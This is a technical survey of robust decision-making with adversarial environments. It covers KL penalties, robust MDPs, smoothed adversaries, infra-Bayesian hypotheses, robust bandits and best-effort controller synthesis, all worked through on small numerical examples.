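D contributes the 0.01 inside the logarithm, which is the same for every policy, so it changes the scores but not their order. The same would be true if D yielded c instead of 0, which would make the constant 0.01 exp(−bc). It also holds for any probability less than 1 that the reference model assigns to D.

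| b | A | B | A without D | B without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.594 | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 0.549 |
| 10 | 0.256 | 0.423 | 0.269 | 0.538 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.207 | 0.507 |

With or without D, B overtakes A at b ≈ 0.64. As b grows, the scores without D approach 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, their guarantees when the class contained only L1 and L2. A very pessimistic analyst who uses a penalty therefore still prefers B to A, as under the worst-case rule before D was added, without having to identify and remove D. Lotteries behave the same way. The best lottery plays A with probability 1/9 + 0.248/b (or always, if b is below about 0.28), so it approaches the original maximin lottery as b grows.

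At b = 100, though, B beats A by only about a billionth, which is enough for a proof but useless for training. Against A, the adversary's Q gives L2 a probability of about one in ten million and D nearly all the rest. An agent trained on environments drawn from Q would learn nothing, as with an unrestricted adversary. Even at b = 10, Q gives D a probability of 13% against A and 69% against B.

A penalty also helps with environments that are only nearly payoff-constant. Suppose N, the almost hopeless partner, replaces D, and A earns 1.0 in both L1 and L2. The worst-case rule still chooses B because B earns 0.001 more with N, but the penalised rule chooses A until b reaches about 16.

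The adversary in these calculations can reweight environments but cannot change the probabilities of chance events inside them. If it could do both, an environment where the policies have equal expected payoffs might still affect their ranking. Suppose one policy gets 0.5 for certain and another gets 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. At b = 1, an adversary that can bias the coin lowers the second policy's score to 0.38. D does not affect the ranking in this way, because its payoff is always exactly 0.

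### Penalties on what other players do

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same penalty to an agent's uncertainty about other players. The other players' current policies are the reference model, and an imaginary adversary is penalized for changing their action probabilities. The resulting score has the same logarithmic form, with a parameter τ in place of b.

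Gonzales and colleagues prove that penalties are more general than hard limits. A hard limit is a penalty of 0 inside the uncertainty set and infinity outside it, but no uncertainty set reproduces the KL penalty. Their proof rescales the payoffs. Doubling every payoff doubles every guarantee under a hard limit, so it can't change the ranking. Under a KL penalty, it has the same effect on the ranking as doubling b. In the worked table, A ranks first at b = 0.4, but B ranks first if all the payoffs double. An analyst who switches from dollars to cents must therefore divide b by 100 to keep the same ranking.

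One of their test games is Stag Hunt. Two players who both hunt the stag earn 4 each, and a player who hunts a hare earns 2 whatever the other does. A player who hunts the stag alone earns 0. Suppose the partner hunts the stag with probability 0.9. Hunting the stag then earns 3.6 on average, but its penalised score is:

−(1/τ) ln[0.9 exp(−4τ) + 0.1]

This falls to 2, the value of the hare, at τ = (ln 9)/2, or about 1.1. A more cautious agent, with a larger τ, hunts the hare and gives up 1.6 on average to protect itself against a partner who fails to cooperate one time in ten.

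Gonzales and colleagues found the same trade-off in a version of the game on a 9 × 9 grid. When trained together, their least cautious agents hunted the stag and earned about 60 as a team, while the most cautious hunted hares and earned about 20. The cautious agents lost much less when the partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of following its trained policy. (The experiments number τ in the opposite direction from the formula, so low values there mean more caution.)

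Risk aversion lowered scores less in Overcooked, where agents with different levels of it scored similarly with their own training partners. When the partner's actions were wrong 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their original score. Agents that aimed for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone, kept less than 40%. Agents that randomised their actions but weren't risk-averse also kept less than 40%, so randomising alone doesn't explain the risk-averse agents' advantage.

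### An adversary that leaves the agent indifferent

In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, the adversary attaches costs to the agent's options instead of reweighting environments. These costs leave every option worth the same, yet only one policy is optimal.

A small case shows why. Suppose the agent is in L1, where A pays 1.0 and B pays 0.5, the reference policy p₀ plays each half the time, and β = 1. The adversary's best reply then charges ln[p(x) / p₀(x)] for option x, which is more for options that the agent plays more often than p₀ does. After subtracting a constant that is the same for every policy, the agent's score is its expected payoff minus KL(p‖p₀)/β:

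| Probability of playing A | Cost of A | Cost of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 0.622 | 0.219 | −0.281 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.693 | No lower limit | 0.307 |

In the middle row, A and B are both worth 0.781 after the adversary's changes to their payoffs. Any mixture of them would earn the same if those changes were fixed, but the adversary chooses them after seeing the policy. If the agent played only A, the adversary would lower A's payoff by 0.693 and could raise B's without limit, because the agent never plays B. Only the 0.622 mixture earns 0.781. D differs because its payoffs stay at 0 whatever the agent's policy is.

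If the agent plays this game inside D, all options have the same payoff, so the score is just −KL(p‖p₀)/β, which is highest when p equals p₀. The agent still has a unique best policy, but only because the analyst supplied the default p₀.

In the paper, the agent's best score for fixed payoffs is (1/β) ln E[exp(βU)], with the expectation under p₀. This approaches the maximum payoff as β goes to infinity, the average as β goes to 0, and the minimum as β goes to minus infinity. Replacing β with −b gives the formula above for the penalised adversary, so a single parameter covers helpful, indifferent and hostile environments.

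### A fresh choice in every state

So far the adversary has chosen once, before play begins. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the uncertainty is about how the environment moves from state to state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the analyst estimates the transition probabilities from data and the adversary may choose any probabilities within a stated distance of the estimate, often measured by relative entropy.

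With no further structure, this problem is very hard. Just computing a fixed policy's worst-case payoff can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist, and the best policy may need to remember the whole history. Most researchers therefore assume *rectangularity*, which lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities in each state separately. If the choices available in each state also form a closed, convex set, the analyst can find a best policy by solving one equation per state:

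v(s) = max over π min over P of Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Here v(s) is the guaranteed payoff from state s onwards, and γ < 1 discounts later rewards. The agent and the adversary each choose only for the current step, and v(s′) accounts for everything after it.

Rectangularity makes the adversary stronger because it removes any link between the adversary's choices in different states. Suppose an agent must pass through two doors, and a steady wind slams the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the same p applies to both doors, the agent's chance of getting through is (1 − p)p, which is never less than 0.24. A rectangular adversary can set p to 0.6 at the first door and 0.4 at the second, which lowers the chance to 0.16.

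The adversary becomes stronger still if it can choose separately for each action as well as each state. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) instead give the adversary one budget per state to divide among the actions. If it can add a total of 0.2 to the failure rates of two equally good routes, the failure rate of an agent that picks a route at random rises by only 0.1. An adversary with a separate budget for each route could add 0.2 to both, and randomising would not help. Ho and colleagues say the shared budget usually leads to better policies, and their algorithms often solve these problems almost as quickly as ordinary ones.

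### Small allowances compound

An adversary that gets a new allowance at every state can do a lot of damage even when each allowance is small, because the effects compound. Suppose an agent has a 0.01 chance at each step of falling into a dead state, where it earns 0 forever. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If the adversary can raise the risk to 0.05, survival drops to 0.95^100, or about 0.006.

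The change at each step has a relative entropy of only 0.041. If the adversary were limited to that total over the entire run, it could reduce the probability of survival only from 0.37 to about 0.23. An analyst who checks the radius at a single state could therefore think the adversary is weak, even though it can almost guarantee that the agent fails.

Entering the dead state amounts to switching to D partway through, since the agent's actions no longer matter. With a radius of ln 100 at each state, the adversary could send the agent there on the first step whatever it did, so all policies would tie. At smaller radii, policies still score better if they make the dead state less likely or earn more before reaching it. Policies that differ only when transitions are more favorable than the worst case can tie, and "best-effort" rules can break those ties.

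One way to stop the compounding is to limit how often the adversary can interfere. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the transition probabilities may depart from the estimate at most k times in a run. If the adversary can raise the risk to 0.05 on only five of the 100 steps, survival is still about 0.30. The model assumes that the agent knows how many departures have already happened, which is often unrealistic because an agent observes the state it reaches but not the transition probabilities.

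Another way is to drop rectangularity and keep the links between states, but this brings back the computational problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refutes earlier claims that a simple method that gradually improves a policy finds a nearly optimal one for any closed and bounded uncertainty set. In the paper's counterexample, the adversary chooses between only two sets of transition probabilities. The method can get stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy costs 0.1.

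Kitamura and colleagues also prove that the method works if every policy has a unique worst case, as in some versions with a penalty. The KL penalty guarantees this when the adversary chooses once, because the exponential reweighting is then the adversary's only best reply. It is not known whether the method works for every set that is rectangular by state.

### Smoothed adversaries

Some adversaries do damage only because they can be extremely precise. Suppose a learner sees a series of numbers between 0 and 1 and must predict whether each one lies above a hidden cut-off. The adversary always shows the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still be, and tosses a coin to decide the answer. The learner is wrong half the time, even though some cut-off fits all the answers. Each round halves the range, so after 20 rounds the adversary must place its next number within a range about a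 millionth wide.

If each number is shifted by random noise spread evenly over a width of 0.001, it has at most a 0.1% chance of landing in the range once the range is a millionth wide. The learner can then answer correctly almost every time. Rakhlin and colleagues call an adversary subject to this noise a *smoothed adversary*, and prove that even exponentially small noise makes such problems learnable, including in many dimensions.

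More recent work replaces the noise with a cap on concentration. In each round, the adversary may give no set of outcomes more than K times its probability under a fixed base distribution. Applied once to the choice among L1, L2 and D, with the reference model as the base, this cap deals with D rather neatly. D is the worst environment for every policy, so the adversary always gives it the maximum probability of K/100. For K between 2 and 100, it can put all the remaining weight on whichever of L1 and L2 is worse for the policy. The guarantee is therefore:

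(1 − K/100) × the policy's lower payoff in L1 and L2

At K = 10, A guarantees 0.18, B guarantees 0.45, and the lottery that plays A with probability 1/9 guarantees 0.5. D lowers every guarantee by the same proportion, so the worst-case rule ranks the options as it did before D was added. The tie returns at K = 100, which is the same threshold as before because a cap of K on the ratio also limits the relative entropy to ln K.

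*Learning with Simulators* (2026) reports that a cap of this kind is now known to make every class of yes-or-no rules with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) learnable, often efficiently. It also points out that a cap in each round makes the rounds close to independent, while many real processes depend strongly on their past. An agent in a dead state, for example, sees the same thing at every step, which violates the cap unless the base distribution gives that observation a probability of at least 1/K. The paper instead restricts the process as a whole, by requiring that an approximate simulator of it exist.

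Most of this research assumes that the learner knows the base distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) assumes the learner knows only that one exists, and lets the adversary choose any bounded values for the quantity the learner must predict. The weaker assumption about the base distribution is more realistic, since a developer may believe that the world is somewhat noisy without being able to describe the noise.

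### Adversaries that make mistakes

A developer who trains an adversary alongside the agent can also weaken the adversary by making its behaviour partly random. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) trains simulated robots while an adversary applies disturbing forces. The adversary receives a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. Its best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−J/α), where J is the agent's payoff after that action and α is a temperature.

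This is the exponential reweighting again, with b = 1/α and a reference model that treats all actions as equally likely. At very high temperatures the adversary acts at random, and as the temperature falls towards 0 it becomes a full worst-case opponent. Reddi and colleagues start with a random adversary and lower the temperature as the agent improves. On several simulated movement and navigation tasks, their agents performed better and were more robust than agents that faced a fully rational adversary from the start.

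However, this restriction is temporary. The adversary is fully rational by the end of training, so the method can't make a trivial problem meaningful, though it does make a hard one easier to learn. If the adversary could cut the robot's power, it would eventually do so all the time. Even the random adversary could be a problem, because treating all actions as equally likely is itself a reference model, and sometimes a very pessimistic one. If cutting the power were one of ten equally likely actions, the robot would almost certainly lose power within 100 steps.

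Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, worry about adversaries that are too capable. In their example, a helicopter controller's adversary can set physical parameters to impossible values, so the controller gives up performance in real conditions to do better in conditions that can't occur. They train a group of adversaries and score the agent by its average payoff against the k adversaries it does worst against.

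In the worked table, averaging over the worst two environments gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0.25, so B wins even though D is always one of the two. But each adversary in the group learns separately, and the objective doesn't prevent several of them from finding D. If k of them do, every policy ties again. The method works best when the adversaries find different weaknesses. Dong and colleagues report that it produced more robust policies than earlier methods on several simulated robots.

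### Where the radius or penalty comes from

For a hard limit, the analyst can set the radius from data. Grand-Clément includes the basic guarantee as an exercise. If the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least 95%, the chosen policy earns at least its calculated worst case with probability at least 95%. This follows because a policy can't earn less than its worst case over a set that contains the true probabilities.

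To apply the same reasoning to the worked table, suppose the analyst has seen n independent draws of the environment, in the proportions 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Under the standard large-sample approximation, a 95% uncertainty set has a radius of about 3/n. With 100 draws the radius is 0.03, and the rule chooses B, by 0.523 to 0.496. With 300 draws the radius is 0.01, and the rule chooses A. More data weakens the adversary, and a radius near ln 100 would mean the analyst had almost no data.

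Data provide little information about rare environments, though. An environment with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 draws. If the analyst uses the observed frequencies as the reference model, an environment that has not appeared gets a probability of 0, and the adversary can't choose it at any radius. This is dangerous if A fails badly and B succeeds in the missing environment, but harmless if the missing environment is D, where the agent's choice doesn't matter. The calculation also assumes that future environments will come from the same distribution as past ones, and robustness is most valuable when they don't.

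Penalties are usually chosen with less evidence. Gonzales and colleagues treat τ as a design choice and test a range of values. In Overcooked, moderate caution worked best with unfamiliar partners, while in Stag Hunt the right amount of caution depends on how reliable the partner is. An analyst who doubts any single setting could also assign prior probabilities to several uncertainty sets and let the agent learn which one holds.

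The adversary's reply is a rough check on b. Against A, the adversary makes L2 exp(0.8b) times as likely as L1, although the reference model makes them equally likely. At b = 1 the ratio is about 2.2, which a cautious analyst might well take seriously. At b = 10 it is about 3,000, which would be hard to defend after even a few observations of L1. D's share of Q is a poor guide because it can be very large without affecting the ranking.

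## A prior over sets of environments

Giving prior probabilities to several uncertainty sets, instead of choosing one, is the central idea of *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel for agents whose models can't describe the whole world. Each hypothesis is a set of environments. The agent finds a policy's worst expected payoff in each set, then averages those worst cases:

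V(π) = Σ_i w_i · min over μ in H_i of U(π, μ)

Here H_i is a hypothesis, w_i is its prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. The formula gives an ordinary average if every set contains a single environment, and the worst-case rule if there is only one set.

The theory's *credal set* comes from earlier work on imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* credits the name to Levi and compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds a different probability function. Kosoy and Appel require the set to be closed and convex, which is no real restriction here because adding mixtures to the set never lowers a guarantee.

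*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) points out that an agent can't treat all environments as equally possible, or even include them all in its prior. Sets of environments are useful here because a set can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements with fixed probabilities, but can describe the people around it only by a range of possible behaviour.

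### Averaging the worst cases

Suppose the set containing L1 and L2 has weight 0.9, and the set containing only D has weight 0.1. A then scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18, and B scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. The lottery that plays A with probability 1/9 scores 0.5. Each score is 0.9 times the guarantee before D was added. The cap on concentration gave the same numbers at K = 10, because there too the adversary could not raise D's probability above 0.1.

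Everything depends on which environments share a set:

| Sets and their weights | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L1, L2} 0.9, {D} 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.45 | B |
| {L1} 0.45, {L2} 0.45, {D} 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.495 | A |
| {L1} 0.5, {L2, D} 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A |
| {L1, D} 0.5, {L2} 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | B |
| {L1, L2, D} 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

If D is in a set of its own, it doesn't affect the comparison. If D shares a set with L2, the worst case in that set is 0 whatever the agent does, so L2 no longer matters and A wins on its performance in L1 alone. If all three environments are in one set, there is a complete tie again.

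The proof that D drops out is short. Suppose hypothesis H₀ gives every policy the same worst case, c. Writing G_i(π) for the worst case of π in H_i, the score is:

V(π) = w₀c + Σ over i ≥ 1 of w_i G_i(π)

The first term is the same for every policy. Removing it and dividing the rest by 1 − w₀ gives the score of an agent that had ruled out H₀ from the start, so the two agents rank all policies identically. This holds for any w₀ below 1, whether the constant is high or low.

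H₀ can have no effect on the choice of policy even if it contains no payoff-constant environment. For example, the set of all combination locks gives every policy a worst case of 0. If each lock is a separate hypothesis instead, the agent enters the sequence that opens the locks with the greatest total prior weight.

### Does the agent have to plan for the worst possible world?

Readers of early accounts of the theory objected that if the set contained every possible environment, the agent would act as if it lived in the worst one, and so do crazy things. For example, a person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it makes little sense to plan the day around that. Partial knowledge doesn't necessarily help. If the agent knows only that the environment will always show a legal chess position, the adversary can answer any move with checkmate.

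Proponents agree that such a broad set gives no guidance. They reply that it is only one hypothesis among many, and that it doesn't affect the choice of policy because every policy does equally badly in it. The choice then depends on hypotheses that constrain the adversary more tightly. One such hypothesis might cap the chance of a stroke.

The reply is correct, but it means dropping the first premise of the earlier argument against the worst-case rule. That premise was that an agent should maximise its guarantee over every environment it can't rule out. An infra-Bayesian agent instead maximises an average of guarantees, each over a smaller set of environments. If its only hypothesis were the set of all environments, the objection would succeed.

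One reader raised a harder case, in which an enemy can do more harm when more energy is available, so the agent might burn energy to keep it from the enemy. This hypothesis still affects the agent's decision, because the agent's choice changes how much harm the enemy can do. Suppose burning energy earns 0.3 whether or not the enemy exists, while acting normally earns 1 in an ordinary world and 0 if the enemy exists. The decision then depends on the prior, and the agent acts normally as long as the ordinary hypothesis has a weight above 0.3.

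### The meteor

Another exchange concerned a gambler choosing among slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling. Suppose the gambler assigns 95% probability to the machines working normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including the meteor. If the meteor makes every choice equally worthless, the second hypothesis doesn't affect which choice is best, so the gambler plays as if the meteor were impossible.

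But doom might not make every choice equal. Someone about to die could still say a tearful goodbye. The payoffs might be:

| Choice | Ordinary world | Meteor | Merged into one set | Separate, weights 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9500 |
| Spend the day on goodbyes | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1905 |
| Phone home, then gamble | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9504 |

If both worlds belong to one set, the worst case is always the meteor, and the gambler should give up gambling for a difference of 0.01. A day of goodbyes then ties with a phone call, although the call barely lowers the gambler's payoff in the ordinary world. If the worlds are separate hypotheses, a day of goodbyes sacrifices far too much in the ordinary world, but the phone call is still worthwhile. The call is worth making if it lowers the payoff in the ordinary world by less than 0.01 × 0.05/0.95, or about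 0.0005.

The same calculation works for N, the almost hopeless partner who led the worst-case rule to choose B even when A earned 1.0 in both L1 and L2. If N is a separate hypothesis, A scores higher than B unless N's weight exceeds 0.998. In general, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with weight w contributes at most w to the difference between two policies' scores. If payoffs are unbounded, an improbable hypothesis with enormous stakes can still determine the decision, as it can for an agent that averages over single environments.

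### What merging costs in practice

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on a choice between two slot machines. One machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the machine that paid more often also had a small chance of costing 1,000.

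The infra-Bayesian agent put safe and risky worlds in one set, with no weights between them, and used an ordinary prior for which machine was better. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both questions:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
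| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it lost almost as much as if it had chosen the worse machine 100 times, because the risky world determined its choice no matter how rare risky worlds were. Merging two hypotheses protects the agent from a bad prior over them, but also prevents it from using a good one.

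### Updating on evidence

The agent has no probabilities to update over the environments within a set, and if it simply conditions each environment on the evidence, it can abandon a good plan. Suppose a signal appears half the time in one environment and 1% of the time in another. The agent earns 0.8 if the signal doesn't appear. If it does, the agent chooses between X and Y. X earns 0.2 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, while Y earns 0.6 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

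Before play, the plan to choose Y guarantees 0.7 and the plan to choose X guarantees only 0.5. The first environment is the worst case for both plans. Once the signal appears, an agent that considers only what can still happen finds a worst case of 0.2 for X and 0.1 for Y, so it switches to X. It now takes the second environment as seriously as the first, although the signal was 50 times less likely there.

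The rule that Aryal and colleagues implement avoids this. It multiplies each environment's remaining payoff by the probability of the evidence in that environment, then adds what the agent would have earned had the evidence been different. In the first environment, Y scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, as before, so the agent sticks to its plan. When each hypothesis contains only one environment, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

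### Regret against a hypothesis

To study how fast such an agent can learn, Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a repeated game now known as the *robust bandit*:

1. The adversary picks a true hypothesis h*, which gives a set of outcome distributions for each action. The agent knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true.
2. In each round, the agent picks an action x.
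3. The adversary picks any distribution from h*(x), and may take everything that has happened so far into account.
4. The agent sees an outcome y from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

The agent's standard is the best worst case that the true hypothesis allows:

V* = max over x of min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)]

Regret over T rounds is TV* minus the agent's expected total reward. It compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will choose within it.

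Suppose the true hypothesis allows L1 or L2 in each round, and the agent must play A or B outright. V* is then 0.5, so an agent that always plays B has no regret, even if the adversary chooses L1 every time and A would have earned twice as much. Its regret would be 0.5 per round if measured against the best action in hindsight.

This is less lenient than it sounds, because an environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once. If the class also includes the hypothesis "always L1", and L1 does occur in every round, that hypothesis is true as well, and its value is 1.0. As Appel and Kosoy note, an agent with low regret for every hypothesis must do about as well as the highest value among the true ones. A hypothesis that allows D in any round has a value of 0, so any agent has low regret for it.

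Without narrower hypotheses, the agent may learn nothing. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the agent knew only that one machine's chance of paying lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both could change every round. It always chose the second machine, because that guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of being paid, and it would have done so even if the first machine had kept paying more.

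Appel and Kosoy chose this standard partly because the alternative, regret against the best action in hindsight, must grow exponentially with the number of steps in some problems with many steps per episode.

The LessWrong post *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* shows what low regret can guarantee when no hypothesis describes the world completely. In its example, an agent predicts a sequence that has a 0 at every position divisible by a perfect square greater than 1, and a 1 everywhere else, so every fourth digit is 0. A conventional learner whose hypotheses are all simple machines could get every digit wrong, because none of those machines produces this sequence and nothing constrains the learner's predictions when the true sequence isn't among its hypotheses.

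An infra-Bayesian agent can include the hypothesis "every fourth digit is 0, and the rest could be anything". Even an adversary that foresees every guess must then allow a quarter of them to be right, so low regret means getting at least about a quarter right on any sequence with this pattern. The agent might still never learn the pattern, because guessing 1 every time would get about 61% of the digits right while missing every fourth one. The post's author is only moderately satisfied with this guarantee. Kosoy replies that overall success matters more than which digits the agent predicts.

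This kind of regret also leaves out irreversible mistakes. The earlier adversary gives every action a loss of 1 forever if the agent's first action was y. Any hypothesis consistent with that environment must allow every action to have a loss of 1, so the hypothesis's value is as low as possible and the agent has no regret after choosing y. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that the theory has no good account of what to do when such traps may exist. Its rule of thumb is that an agent can learn a class of hypotheses if no short-lived mistake causes too much loss under any of them.

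### Which hypotheses an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy give a general test based on how much reward an agent could lose under hypotheses that its observations can barely distinguish from its current forecast. Let ε measure how far those hypotheses are from the forecast. If the potential loss shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the forecaster's errors accumulate slowly enough, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a regret bound.

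The test doesn't always give an exact growth rate. When the loss shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring forecasting errors, but the lower bound grows only as T^(1/2).

Their forecaster works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts keep contradicting it. The algorithm sets odds that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever. An additional pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. With 1,000 hypotheses and 95% confidence, the forecasts' total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most about 10.6 over any number of rounds, on a scale where the largest possible error in one round is 1.

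Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where the adversary can choose each transition from an unknown set. If the expected total reward is bounded, regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows more slowly with T than the previous one, which grew as T^(2/3), but it depends much more heavily on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and adjusting for the different reward scales, the new bound is better only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

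### Which hypotheses a computer can learn quickly

Those bounds limit how many rounds the agent needs, but not how long it must compute between rounds. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case in which both are manageable. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The result requires all of the following:

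- The possible actions form a ball, and so do the possible outcomes.
- The reward is linear in the action and the outcome.
- Each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome, and leaves at least one possible average for every action.
- The solutions to those equations never come close to just grazing the ball of outcomes, where a small error in the equations could greatly change what is possible.

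The algorithm maintains a region of average outcomes that it treats as plausible. It scores each action by the lowest value of the reward plus a penalty for outcomes outside the region, much like the penalised adversary of the previous section, and plays the action with the highest score. It keeps playing that action until the observed average strays too far from the region, then enlarges the region and chooses again. It enlarges the region only about log T times.

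If the penalty has strength λ, each of these periods adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds about another 1/λ. Total regret is therefore about λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ to √T gives the stated rate. Kosoy and Pathak's version had regret of order T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

Small changes to the conditions make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes) or letting the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In both cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find its best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is still hard. These results suggest that efficient exact methods will need very special hypotheses,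 though they don't rule out useful approximations.

### Choosing the sets and the prior

The regret bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class, so the prior weights matter less as the number of rounds grows. They matter a great deal when the agent makes only one decision, or when no evidence could distinguish the hypotheses in time.

Evidence can't determine how to group the environments. In the earlier table, different groupings of L1, L2 and D led to A, B or a tie. One proposal is to start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses. These are too detailed to work with, so the analyst replaces each with a manageable set that contains it. The analyst still has to decide what counts as simple and how much detail to discard.

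Discarding too much puts D in every set, which brings back the tie, but discarding too little risks leaving out the true environment. With the set {L1, L2}, B is guaranteed to earn at least 0.5. With {L1} alone, A is guaranteed to earn 1.0, but an agent that chooses A on that basis earns 0.2 if the environment turns out to be L2.

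## Choosing among policies with the same worst case

An analyst can also leave the environment class unchanged, including D, and apply a second test to the policies that tie. The usual test is *dominance*. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is called Pareto optimal, *best-effort*, or admissible.

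In the worked table, B dominates C. A lottery over policies can also dominate a policy. Suppose a policy F earns 0.7 in L1, 0.35 in L2 and 0 in D. F beats B in L1 and A in L2, so neither A nor B dominates it. But a coin toss between A and B earns 0.75 in L1 and 0.4 in L2, so it dominates F.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each is better in one environment. No lottery between A and B dominates another either, because playing A more often raises the payoff in L1 and lowers it in L2.

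The Pareto optimality test also depends on the class of environments. It would reject no policy if the class contained all computable environments, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in that class.

### Controllers that keep trying

Computer scientists developed best-effort strategies for *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of a controller from a description of what it must achieve. Synthesis programs usually treat this as a game in which the controller and its environment take turns moving on a finite graph. A state is winning if the controller can force success from there, and losing otherwise. In the classical theory, all strategies from a losing state are equally good.

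Suppose a controller needs data from a server. At each step it can send a request, wait or shut down for good, and it succeeds if the server ever answers. The server may never answer, so no controller can guarantee success. A silent server corresponds to D, and a controller that shuts down immediately has the same guarantee as one that keeps sending requests.

*Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (Faella, 2008) argues that a controller should still do its best when it cannot guarantee success, because many environments are not really opponents. Their behaviour may be random or even helpful, and the model often gives them more options than they have in practice. For example, a controller that keeps sending requests to a server dominates one that shuts down, because some servers do answer.

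Faella proves that a strategy is best-effort exactly when it meets two conditions after every history it can produce:

- If the controller can force success from there, the strategy does so.
- If success is possible only with the environment's help, the strategy succeeds against at least one way the environment might continue.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose strategy σ meets both, and a rival succeeds in some environment where σ fails. Once the two first make different moves, their histories differ, so another environment could help σ from then on and obstruct the rival. By the second condition, σ succeeds with suitable help. Some environment can obstruct the rival, because otherwise the controller could have forced success before the split, and σ would have done so in the original environment. So σ succeeds in the new environment and the rival fails, which means the rival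 doesn't dominate σ.

The argument relies on environments that react to the agent. For example, a controller that sends a request at every other step is best-effort, because some server might answer only after a pause in requests. But if the steps at which the server would answer a request are fixed in advance, requesting at every step dominates requesting at every other step. Dominance therefore rejects more policies when the class contains only unresponsive environments.

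Faella also considers maximising the probability of success when the environment chooses uniformly at random among its available moves. This gives a fuller ranking than dominance, but it requires a much stronger assumption about the environment.

Finding a best-effort strategy takes little more computation than finding an ordinary one. For many common goals, the program can combine a strategy that forces success from winning states with one that relies on the environment's help in all other states. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) studies tasks that finish in a finite number of steps. A best-effort strategy always exists for these tasks, and if any strategy guarantees success, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that do. Finding one has the same worst-case complexity as finding a strategy that guarantees success. The fastest of the paper's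 three implementations outperformed leading tools that look only for guaranteed success.

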